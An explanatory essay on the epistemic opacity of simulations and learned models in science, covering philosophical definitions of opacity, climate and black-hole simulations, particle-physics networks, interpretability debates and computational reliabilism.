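# Interpreting black-box machine-learning models in science

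## What makes a scientific model opaque

Scientists build models, which are simplified representations of some part of the world, to predict what will happen and to understand why. For most of the history of science, a person could work through a model with pen and paper. Many models now exist only as computer programs, and most of these are either simulations or learned models. A simulation computes how a system behaves from equations or rules that people wrote. A learned model, such as a neural network, the best-known kind, has numerical settings that an algorithm fitted to data.

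A scientist may have a model's complete program and see it give good answers, yet be unable to follow how it reached them. Philosophers call a process opaque when its user does not know all the steps or elements that matter for judging its result. A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

Black boxes can be extremely useful. Claus Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the neural network AlphaFold 2 has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins, and that comparisons with data suggest a high fraction are very accurate. But opacity still worries the people who depend on such models. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, whose sorting software keeps about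 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Some of them wanted to use neural networks for the sorting. Others called the idea a nightmare because nobody could then reconstruct why the software had discarded a given collision, and because such a network would offer little insight into new physics.

### How the two kinds of model compute

A simulation advances a system through time in small steps. Take a cup of coffee at temperature T in a room at 20 °C. The coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between the two temperatures, which gives the equation dT/dt = −k(T − 20). A computer replaces the smooth change with jumps of length Δt:

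T(new) = T(old) − k · Δt · (T(old) − 20)

With k = 0.1 per minute, a step of one minute and a starting temperature of 80 °C, the program gives 74, then 68.6, then 63.7 °C. The exact solution after three minutes is 64.4 °C. Half-minute steps give 64.1 °C, which is closer but takes twice as many calculations.

A climate model such as HadCM3, from the British Met Office, works on the same principle but involves far more quantities. It divides the atmosphere and the ocean into cells and updates the state of every cell at each step. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, defines a computer simulation as a method that traces how a system develops by solving the model's equations, perhaps only in part and approximately. Some simulations use rules for individual agents instead of equations, but they also proceed step by step.

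A neural network has no equations for its subject. It consists of simple units in layers, and each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by numbers called weights, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. A toy task from Anders Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, is small enough to show the whole computation. The task is to label red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". Let x₁ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and x₂ be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. A network with two units in the middle can do it:

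h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

For a red cylinder, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. For a red box, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y = 0. The outputs for the other two cases are also correct.

These weights are hand-picked, but in practice people choose the network's layout and training rule, and a training algorithm finds the weights. The algorithm starts from random values, runs the network on examples that people have labeled, and computes the total error L. It then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error, by the rule w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over many small batches of examples until the error stops falling. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and gives a score for each possible label. Large networks of this type have millions or billions of weights.

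### Humphreys's definitions

Most philosophical work on the subject starts from Paul Humphreys. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he argued that many simulations are opaque "epistemically", or in a way that bears on knowledge, because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart).

Five years later, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave a general definition. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when at least one epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X at t. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the process, so a program may be opaque to a new doctoral student in October but not in March. What counts as relevant can also vary. One mathematician needs to see a certain step before accepting a proof, while another finds the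 same step too trivial to include.

Humphreys added a stronger notion, which his book had not separated from the weaker one. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements, however long X studies it. A person who checked one addition per second, day and night, would need more than three decades to check the billion that an ordinary laptop does in about a second. Humphreys thought this kind of opacity was new in science, because before the 1940s theorists could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to people.

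Humphreys attributed opacity partly to speed, but Creel points out that even trivial programs run too fast for anyone to watch, and a programmer can still read their code and logs afterwards. Opacity comes instead from size and complexity. Checking a long enough run line by line would take longer than a human lifetime, and even someone who finished might not be able to say how the steps work together.

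Beisbart raises a harder objection, which is that it is unclear which elements are relevant. If an element is something large, such as the state of the whole simulated climate at one date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters, since a microscope's user does not have to know everything that happens inside it either.

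Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition, which Beisbart discusses. They treat a simulation as a long argument from the starting conditions and the model's assumptions to the output, and call it opaque when nobody can survey all the steps of that justification. The idea comes from mathematics, where the proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The whole computation is too long to check by hand however it is divided into steps, so their definition avoids the objection. Beisbart still finds it too narrow, since people want more from a simulation than assurance that the arithmetic is right. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Because this definition allows for degrees of opacity, it suits practising scientists better than a yes-or-no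 test that would count almost every modern program as opaque.

Opacity also has more ordinary sources. A company may keep its code secret, a research group may publish too little of its method, or a biologist may run a statistics package without the training to understand it. Disclosure solves the first two problems, and teaching or a well-chosen collaborator solves the third. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, lists lack of technical skill and failure to meet standards of good practice among the usual explanations, but argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any limitation of the user. The discussion from here on covers only the harder cases, in which a skilled person with full access to the program still cannot follow it.

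### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational scientists should stop insisting on transparency where opacity is unavoidable. Creel thinks this is premature, because "transparency" covers several kinds of knowledge and a scientist may be able to get one without the others. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, the code and a particular run of the program.

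Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. A climate model can lack it even though people wrote its equations, because such models are built up piece by piece. A team joins a model of the ocean to one of the atmosphere, adds sea ice and vegetation, and patches whatever breaks. Creel, following Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, calls these patches kludges, meaning local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. With enough kludges, the algorithm the computer runs may no longer match the one in the documentation.

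An image classifier involves two algorithms. Any specialist knows the first, the training rule, which fits in a line or two. The second is the procedure the trained network uses to classify images, and people have little information about it beyond the network's weights.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can implement the same algorithm in many ways, and the implementation can contain unnoticed mistakes. In Creel's best example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the distribution of galaxies, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Climate models are vulnerable to the same problem because they are so large, and rely on so many ready-made functions, that it may be impossible to map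 their parts and interactions accurately.

An image classifier is hard to understand for a different reason. Its parts are tiny and much alike, and anyone with the weights can trace a picture through them. This trace fully explains the toy network above, but for a network with thousands of units it is a list of numbers, and someone who reads all of it still cannot tell how much each unit contributed or why the network classified the picture as a dog.

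Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Similarly, a faulty processor or an error in the initial sea-temperature data could cause a climate simulation to go wrong.

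For classifiers, the data matter most. Creel recounts how Google researchers probed a network that recognised everyday objects. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered the image to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had rarely, if ever, shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They regarded the arms as a mistake to correct, but Creel points out that this was partly a decision. Dumbbells exist for lifting, so one could defend the arm as part of the concept.

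Creel's examples support her claim that a model can have one kind of transparency without the others. The Google team learned something important about the training data without finding out which units were responsible, and the usual remedy in such cases is to retrain on better pictures rather than adjust individual weights. Her division is most useful for identifying which kind of transparency a given method provides. A doctor with a doubtful diagnosis and an engineer with a crashing program need different kinds.

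### How a network learned, and what it learned

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, divides the opacity of neural networks differently. People may not know *how* a network learns, meaning how training changes the function it computes in response to data, or they may not know *what* it has learned, meaning which features of the data now drive its predictions. Søgaard reports that Boge thinks the second kind of ignorance does not reduce to the first and is unique to deep networks. The dumbbell case shows why one might separate them. The noise pictures revealed what the network had come to rely on without anyone having to reconstruct how its weights changed during training. A mathematician might also prove a good deal about how training behaves in general without knowing that arms mattered to this network.

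Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity, both of which he treats as forms of Creel's functional opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. To test which properties of networks are enough to produce these kinds of opacity, he takes a model that everyone can follow and adds one property at a time.

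Non-linear functions do not by themselves make a model opaque. The function max(0, x) in the toy network works like a tax that starts above a threshold, which people can understand. Size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, because people can follow two or three nested if-then rules but not a million. It is not enough to make a model training-opaque, because in some very large models each setting is still a simple statistic that one could compute directly from the data. The settings of a neural network are not simple statistics of this kind. Two copies that start with identical weights and train on the same examples in a different order will respond to different examples during training.

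Søgaard questions Boge's claim that ignorance of what was learned is unique to deep networks. Researchers commonly find inference-opacity in other learning algorithms, so if this ignorance is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity. Søgaard does not say how. A scientist can still ask both of Boge's questions about any learned model, and for someone who hopes to discover something about nature, the question of what was learned is usually more pressing.

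### Understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon

The discussion so far has been about how a model works. Scientists usually care more about how the phenomenon works, and explaining one may not explain the other.

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Counters of two colours stand for households of two groups, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. A row of six shows the mechanism. Suppose each counter wants just one adjacent neighbour of its own colour, and otherwise moves beside the nearest counter that matches it. Start from perfect alternation and deal with the discontented counters from the left:

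| Move | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O |
| The first X moves | O X X O X O |
| The first O moves | X X O O X O |
| The lone X moves | X X X O O O |

After three moves the colours have separated completely, although no rule made the counters avoid the other colour. Nothing in this process is opaque. Humphreys notes that researchers worked through the first versions of Schelling's model by hand, but that almost all simulations today are far beyond what people can do unaided.

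Yet someone who understands the model perfectly may not know why a real city is segregated. The model shows that mild preferences *could* produce the pattern, but finding out whether they did in Chicago requires evidence from outside the model about why families moved there, what landlords and banks allowed, and what the law said. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents.

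Ignorance of a model's workings can also be harmless. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, cite Sullivan's example of a scientist who can use a routine that calculates factorials without knowing how its author coded it. Similarly, a reader of Schelling gains nothing by learning which programming language a later version of his model uses.

Why a model produces a result and whether that result holds for the real world are easy questions to confuse, because the same number is often used to answer both. In Beisbart's example, a climate simulation produces the output 0.44. As a description of the model, this means that the average sea level in the simulated world rises by 0.44 metres over some period. Scientists need further justification to conclude that the real sea will rise by about that much under the same emissions. An opaque program makes it hard to see why the simulated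 sea rose. Even if every line of code were clear, scientists could still doubt whether the model fits the Earth.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs, so it concerns the model rather than the phenomenon being studied. Beisbart and Räz show that usage varies. Some computer scientists require that people can understand a system's operations. Others ask for relevant knowledge about relationships that the data contain or the model has learned, which goes some way towards understanding the phenomenon.

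Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, separate interpretability from explanation altogether. They argue that an output is explained if it follows deductively from the relevant laws and facts, and that a longer list of premises explains it no less. By that standard, the three lines of arithmetic for the red cylinder explain the toy network's answer, and a billion lines would explain a large network's answer equally well. On their account, complexity destroys understanding but not explanation, and interpretation turns one explanation into another that people can understand better. Beisbart and Räz object that this departs from common usage, since researchers who want interpretability do not normally think they already have an explanation. That is a fair objection to how the word is used, but Erasmus and his colleagues are still right that someone can read a complete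 record of a computation without understanding it any better.

One of two broad routes to interpretability is to use a readable model, which is simple or structured enough for people to understand directly. Søgaard's own solution to the task with boxes and cylinders is an example. For red objects, it answers 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box; for blue objects, it does the reverse. This rule gives the same four answers as the network and is simple enough for a child to apply. Many researchers call such models inherently interpretable, although the label is accurate only when the models are small.

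The other route is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a black box after training. Such a method might mark the parts of a photograph that most affected the label, or fit a simpler model that approximates the black box for cases close to the one being explained. The method leaves the black box unchanged, so the explanation can be wrong about it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Beisbart and Räz quote, warns that post-hoc explanations of current black boxes "are often not reliable, and can be misleading".

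## Why simulations and learned models raise the same demand for explanation

Scientists ask much the same questions about climate models, whose equations people wrote, and neural networks, whose weights nobody wrote. They want to know which part to change when a model gets something wrong, and whether a model that gets something right will still be right under conditions that nobody has tested.

### Errors that nobody can trace

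Climate modellers build separate modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and so on. Ideally, they could test each module alone and trace any error in the whole model to the module that caused it. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this stops working once a model is complex enough. Data then count for or against only the model as a whole, a condition Lenhard and Winsberg call confirmation holism.

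In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, a 2016 conference draft, Lenhard blames the loss of modularity on three common practices: parameterization, tuning and the use of kludges. Clouds are too small for a model's grid, so modellers parameterize them, using a sub-model to represent their effect at the scale of a grid cell (O'Loughlin 2023). Theory does not settle every number in such sub-models, and modellers tune the rest until the whole model matches observations. They also add kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory. Each practice fits a module to the rest of the model, so how well the module performs there is a poor guide to its quality.

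Suppose a cloud module reflects 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight, and modellers have tuned the sea ice to absorb 3 watts too much. The errors cancel, and the simulated planet has the right temperature. If the modellers then install a perfect cloud module, the planet becomes too warm, and they may conclude that the new module is worse than the old one. The original model is also less trustworthy than it looks, because in a warmer world with less ice, the error in the ice would shrink while the error in the clouds remained.

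Real models have many more modules and many more such adjustments. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to attribute a climate model's results to particular assumptions. They therefore doubt that climate models will converge on one forecast. Their claim matters in practice because some recent models gave implausibly high values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The conference abstract *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether scientists can still find the cause by working through such a model piece by piece.

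Particle physicists seem to have kept their simulations in better order. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* describes the software that simulates collisions in ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Its roughly 250,000 lines of code come with some 70,000 lines of comments, and developers regularly test components both alone and together. They also know where modules overlap. For example, two modules can generate the same set of particles, so the program applies a correction to count each outcome only once. Boge and Grünke suggest that climate scientists have a harder task because they rely on field observations instead of controlled experiments and have no single core theory like the Standard Model of particle physics. If so, the severity of holism depends on how well a field can test the parts of its models separately.

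### The black hole at the centre of the galaxy

Astrophysicists faced a similar problem with Sagittarius A\*, an object at the centre of our galaxy that is about four million times as massive as the Sun. It is almost certainly a black hole, and hot, magnetised gas surrounds it. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed it in April 2017. Astronomers produced an image from the data without using simulations of the gas, but they needed simulations to interpret it physically.

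Each simulation begins with a ring of gas around a spinning black hole and a weak magnetic field. The program solves the equations for a magnetised fluid in curved space-time, and the gas becomes turbulent and falls inwards. A second program then calculates the light that would reach Earth. To do so, it needs the temperature of the electrons, which the fluid equations do not provide. The gas is so thin that electrons and ions rarely collide, and their temperatures can differ. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2023), in *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. V*, used a simple formula for the ratio of ion temperature to electron temperature:

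R = R_high · β² / (1 + β²) + 1 / (1 + β²)

Here β is the pressure of the gas divided by the pressure of the magnetic field. If R_high is 40, the ions are about 1.4 times as hot as the electrons where magnetic pressure dominates (β = 0.1) and about 39.6 times as hot where gas pressure dominates (β = 10). Theories differ widely on how such a gas heats its electrons, so the team tried values of R_high from 1 to 160.

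The standard models, which the collaboration calls fiducial, all use this formula. They also assume that the gas orbits in the plane of the black hole's equator, either with its spin or against it. The team varied the spin, the strength of the magnetic field, the viewing angle and R_high. The collaboration's overview, *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2023), covers 200 of these models. Each of them faced eleven observational constraints:

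| Source of the constraint | What the team compared |
|---|---|
| Event Horizon Telescope data (5) | Overall size; the pattern of signal strength across pairs of telescopes; the diameter, width and asymmetry of a ring fitted to the data |
| Other observations (4) | Brightness and size at a lower radio frequency; infrared brightness; X-ray luminosity |
| Variability (2) | Flicker in total brightness over three hours; changes in the structure of the source |

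Most of the tests rejected a model if it had less than a 1% chance of being consistent with the data. A correct model could fail by bad luck, but the probability of its failing at least one of eleven such tests is only 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. About 98% of the standard models had an acceptable size and 54% had an acceptable ring diameter, but none passed all eleven tests. The models did worst on variability, since light from nearly all the strongly magnetised ones flickered too much. Without the two variability tests, two standard models would have passed in every version of the simulation.

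The team also tried exploratory models, which changed some of the standard assumptions. In some, the electrons had a different spread of energies. In others, the disk of gas was tilted, or winds from nearby stars fed the black hole. Six of these models passed every test at first. But the team had run most exploratory models for at most half as long as the standard ones, so each provided about nine three-hour samples of brightness instead of 18 or 28. With so few samples, a model that flickered too much could still pass. When the team ran the six for longer, every one failed at least one test.

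Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that these failures reveal opacity. A model can be wrong without being opaque if scientists know what is wrong with it. In this case, the collaboration thought that the models probably lacked some physics, but it could not rule out a faulty measurement, a misapplied test or a numerical error. Astrophysicists also use the simulations to infer the source's properties and then use those properties to check the simulations, which makes mistakes harder to locate. Doboszewski and Elder adopt Winsberg's description of climate models as opaque when their users do not fully understand which features account for successes and failures. The simulations of Sagittarius A\* are opaque by that standard. The same kind of simulation caused less trouble for the black hole in the galaxy M87, where the collaboration could identify a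 class of models that matched the source.

This argument combines two kinds of ignorance. Astrophysicists may not know why a simulation disagrees with the data, and they may not know which of its assumptions produce the excess flicker. Only the second kind makes the simulation opaque, since a telescope that measured the flicker wrongly would leave them puzzled even if the simulation were perfectly transparent. The team also partly understood how its assumptions affected the results. It could explain, for example, that many edge-on models failed because gas moving towards the observer creates a bright spot that washes out the expected pattern in the signal. It estimated that a 30% reduction in flicker would reconcile many strongly magnetised models with the data, and it named cooling and viscosity among the effects that might cause such a reduction. The simulations are therefore opaque in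 Winsberg's sense, as Doboszewski and Elder say, but only partly.

### From collision data to frontier AI

Particle physicists began to ask similar questions about neural networks once the networks outperformed methods that they understood. Boge and Grünke recount a 2014 experiment by Pierre Baldi and colleagues, who wanted to detect a hypothetical heavy relative of the Higgs boson among ordinary collisions that leave the same debris. Physicists normally combine the measured energies E and momenta p of the debris into a mass. For two particles, in units where the speed of light is 1, the formula is:

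m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

If two particles came from the decay of a single particle, the mass calculated from their combined energy and momentum is that particle's mass, so a new particle would appear as a peak in the distribution of calculated masses. Baldi's team trained networks on 2.6 million simulated collisions. Deep networks given only basic measurements, such as momenta, beat shallow networks and decision trees that were also given the calculated masses. Deep networks given only the calculated masses did worse than those given only the basic measurements.

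The physicists' formulas had evidently left out something useful, but the networks did not show what it was. In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) wrote that physicists want to know because they hope to learn or confirm the underlying physics and need to account for systematic errors in their measurements. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020) describes the same satisfaction with the networks' performance and frustration with their opacity.

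Outside physics, the demand for explanation came from decisions about people. Doboszewski and Elder discuss COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose owner kept its workings secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black people, based on a model that imitated its outputs. Cynthia Rudin objected that a successful imitation does not show how the original reaches its scores. Around the same time, the American defence research agency DARPA set up a programme called Explainable AI to develop systems whose reasoning users could understand. Explainable AI grew into a research field, but at the end of the decade Boge and Grünke thought it was still at an early stage.

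*A Step Toward Interpretability* (2025) notes that particle physics should be an easy case, because it has an underlying theory, nearly perfect simulated data and enormous experimental datasets, but the paper still offers only a first step. By then, people also wanted explanations of the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers should learn to inspect such systems before they become much more powerful.

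Scientists increasingly use these systems in their own research. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4,945,090 papers that mentioned at least one. They labelled some techniques as tools for inference, which researchers use to understand a mechanism, and others as tools for prediction. The inference group included linear and logistic regression, which fit a simple equation to data, and the prediction group included neural networks.

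In the 1990s, such papers made up less than 2% of the literature in every broad domain of science. Over the whole period, they accounted for 15% of papers in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine. Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature in all four domains the team studied. In the health and social sciences, regression has grown more slowly than the literature. Between 2015 and 2021, the fastest-growing methods were mostly networks that researchers could train on their own data and describe in a methods section. After 2022, large language models grew fastest. Researchers who use a commercial model usually control only the prompt, while a company controls the weights and training data, so secrecy adds to the technical opacity. Méndez Isla and colleagues ask how peer reviewers should judge claims that depend on a system nobody outside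 the company can inspect.

These figures are rough. A researcher may run a regression without mentioning it in the abstract, or use logistic regression purely to predict, and the labels don't capture either case. The change is also uneven, since regression held roughly steady in the social sciences, business and economics between the periods before and after 2015. Over the full period, logistic regression was the most common technique, with 11% of the papers, compared with 4% for deep learning.

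### Terms that people wrote and weights that nobody wrote

Simulations can give an explanation more to work with, because people chose what their parameters mean. An astrophysicist who doubts the formula for electron temperature knows what R_high stands for, so she can compare it with theories of how plasma heats up and argue about whether 40 is a reasonable value. Nobody can argue that way about a weight in one of Baldi's networks, because an algorithm chose it to reduce the error and no person gave it a meaning. Such a network, with five hidden layers of 300 units each, also has 300⁵ (more than two trillion) routes from the first hidden layer to the last.

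Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of simulations to complexity, and the opacity of learned models partly to the method. A scientist repeatedly intervenes to improve a simulation, but a network adjusts its weights over thousands of rounds without guidance, and the final weights contain no record of the steps. Boge adds in a later article, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, that size is not the whole explanation, because even in a network small enough to inspect, it may be unclear at first what each unit contributes.

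Boge and Grünke ask whether machine learning makes science opaque in a new way. They extend Humphreys's idea of essential opacity from a particular person to every possible agent, and call a process *fundamentally* opaque if no possible agent ever knows all the relevant facts about it. Their test case is the demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which has unlimited powers of calculation. Given the code and the starting values, the demon could follow every step of a climate simulation or of a network's training. So neither process is fundamentally opaque, even though people cannot follow either.

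The demon might still not know which physics makes a network successful. Chang and his colleagues investigated this by removing one kind of information at a time. In one test, networks had to distinguish collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. The team reweighted the data to make the distribution of mass flat, and new networks trained on the reweighted data did no better than guessing. Boge takes this as evidence that the original network had discovered the relevant mass for itself. The result shows that the network's success depended on information about mass, but not that the network calculated a mass as a physicist would. The team knew which variable to remove because it had put the new particle into the simulated data. For an unexpected signal in real data, no known procedure leads from a network's output to the correct theory. Boge and Grünke call this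 problem model-opacity and speculate that it may be fundamental.

Even so, they do not consider it new. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives the red line at 656 nm. Balmer could not explain the pattern, and physicists had no explanation until early quantum theory. Boge and Grünke also find precedents for the other kinds of opacity. Scientists have long relied on colleagues' specialised work without following it in detail, and on instruments they only partly understand. The ATLAS team, for instance, had to use collision data to map the material in a new layer of its own detector. Boge and Grünke allow one real difference: a physicist can ask a human discoverer what intuition led to a result but cannot ask a network.

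In later work, Grünke and Boge put more weight on what is distinctive about learned models. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, holds that opacity does not in principle prevent us from gaining knowledge from simulations, whereas model-opacity could be a source of fundamental opacity in machine learning. Boge now says that AI does not make science more deeply opaque than before, but he still counts ignorance of what a network has learned as a new dimension of opacity.

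The difference between simulations and learned models is also arguably one of degree. Not every term in a simulation has a clear physical meaning. The ATLAS software includes formulas with free parameters that physicists fitted to measurements because they lacked detailed information about the detector's materials, and a kludge in a climate model may not represent anything in nature. Both kinds of model can also have what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. But so little of a network has an intended meaning that someone studying it usually has to discover what its parts do, while someone studying a simulation can start from what its developers meant each part to do.

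### Doubts about the demand itself

Some critics think the demand for interpretability is confused. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2018) argued that researchers use the word for different properties and want those properties for different reasons, including trust, knowledge of causes and fair decisions. In Méndez Isla and colleagues' summary, he separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which may justify a result without revealing the mechanism. Lipton also questioned whether linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs can be harder to understand than a network with a few familiar ones.

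Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, went further and doubted that there is a single black-box problem to solve. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justified result or a decision free of discrimination. She argued that they should look for the best way to reach that goal, which may not involve interpreting the model. An auditor who suspects discrimination, for instance, could compare a program's error rates for different groups. Researchers overlook such solutions when they treat interpretability as the goal. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) partly supports her view, noting that opening a black box resolves only some aspects of opacity, since scientists may also know too little about the data that went in.

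Lipton's point is a good reason to be specific, and scientists often can be. Boge and Grünke count a fact about a process as relevant if it helps to justify accepting the output or gives insight into how the process produced it. These are close to the two reasons that Chang and his colleagues gave, and they apply equally to simulations. Krishnan's advice works well for justification, because scientists can sometimes check that a result is reliable without knowing how the model reached it. It works less well when they want insight, because then they need an explanation. More observations of Sagittarius A\* could confirm that the simulated gas flickers too much, but they would not show astrophysicists which assumption to change.

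## Deciding whether a reliable black box is enough

A scientist with a black-box model should first decide whether to explain it. Explaining a model takes time, and the explanation may be wrong. Correct answers are enough for some purposes, so the decision depends on what the model is for.

| Goal | Example | What the scientist needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening data | Finding asteroid trails in old telescope images | A way to check what the model selects and to estimate what it misses |
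| Predicting | Working out the shape of a protein | Evidence that the model is accurate on cases like the new one |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Noticing that two properties of a knot may be related | A separate way to test the suggestion |
| Explaining | Finding the mechanism behind a cancer | Knowledge of what the model's success depends on, and evidence that nature works the same way |

Screening usually requires the least understanding of how a model works. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project in which volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a classifier on the volunteers' results and ran it on the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. The classifier was useful even though about a third of its finds went unconfirmed, because experts checked what it flagged and the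 images stayed in the archive. The sorting software at the Large Hadron Collider is a harder case, since nobody can recover a collision that it has discarded. Physicists could save a random sample of the discarded collisions to see what they are losing.

### Computational reliabilism

The main philosophical defence of relying on black boxes is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed for simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It adapts process reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works.

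Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the idea to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand. He also distinguishes reliability from a good record, because a reliable algorithm tends to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases nobody has tried yet.

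Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so scientists have to look for signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance includes error rates, comparison with real data, careful data handling and the use of methods that have worked before. Past failures also count. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
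- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and testing by other people. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes these as established practices that allow people to contest, audit and correct claims of reliability.

A black box's suggestions need scrutiny, as a case from the COVID-19 pandemic shows. A search program called BenevolentAI, which drew on a large body of biomedical knowledge, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity, and the team that had proposed it accepted these limits.

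Durán's main example of misplaced trust is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that their procedure did not find patterns where none existed.

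Durán denies that the score justified calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to research on either. His verdict is right, but it does not quite follow from his definition. Under that definition, a network that classified new people correctly most of the time would be reliable whether or not it used any criminology. The better objection is that the tests gave little reason to expect such accuracy. If the two groups' photographs had come from different kinds of camera, for instance, the network could have relied on that difference and still passed the test with random labels. A connection to established science matters here because it gives people a reason to expect success on new cases.

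A second difficulty is that an algorithm can be reliable without anyone having good reason to think so. Suppose two laboratories use equally reliable programs, but only one has tested its program. Durán's definition appears to treat both laboratories as justified. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the theory can guide action only if the people assessing reliability have a justification available to them. They add that the assessment must consider the ethical stakes and usually requires institutions that divide the work. Durán's indicators cover much of what a responsible laboratory would look for, but he admits he has no general way to weigh them when they conflict.

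### How much a track record proves

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 300 independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a classifier makes no errors on about 300 test cases, the scientist can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. The bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases without an error, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use, since a classifier with that error rate would mislabel about 10,000 images in a million.

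The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 cases are ten scans from each of 30 patients, and the classifier tends to get a patient's scans all right or all wrong, she effectively has only 30 cases. The bound then rises to 9.5%.

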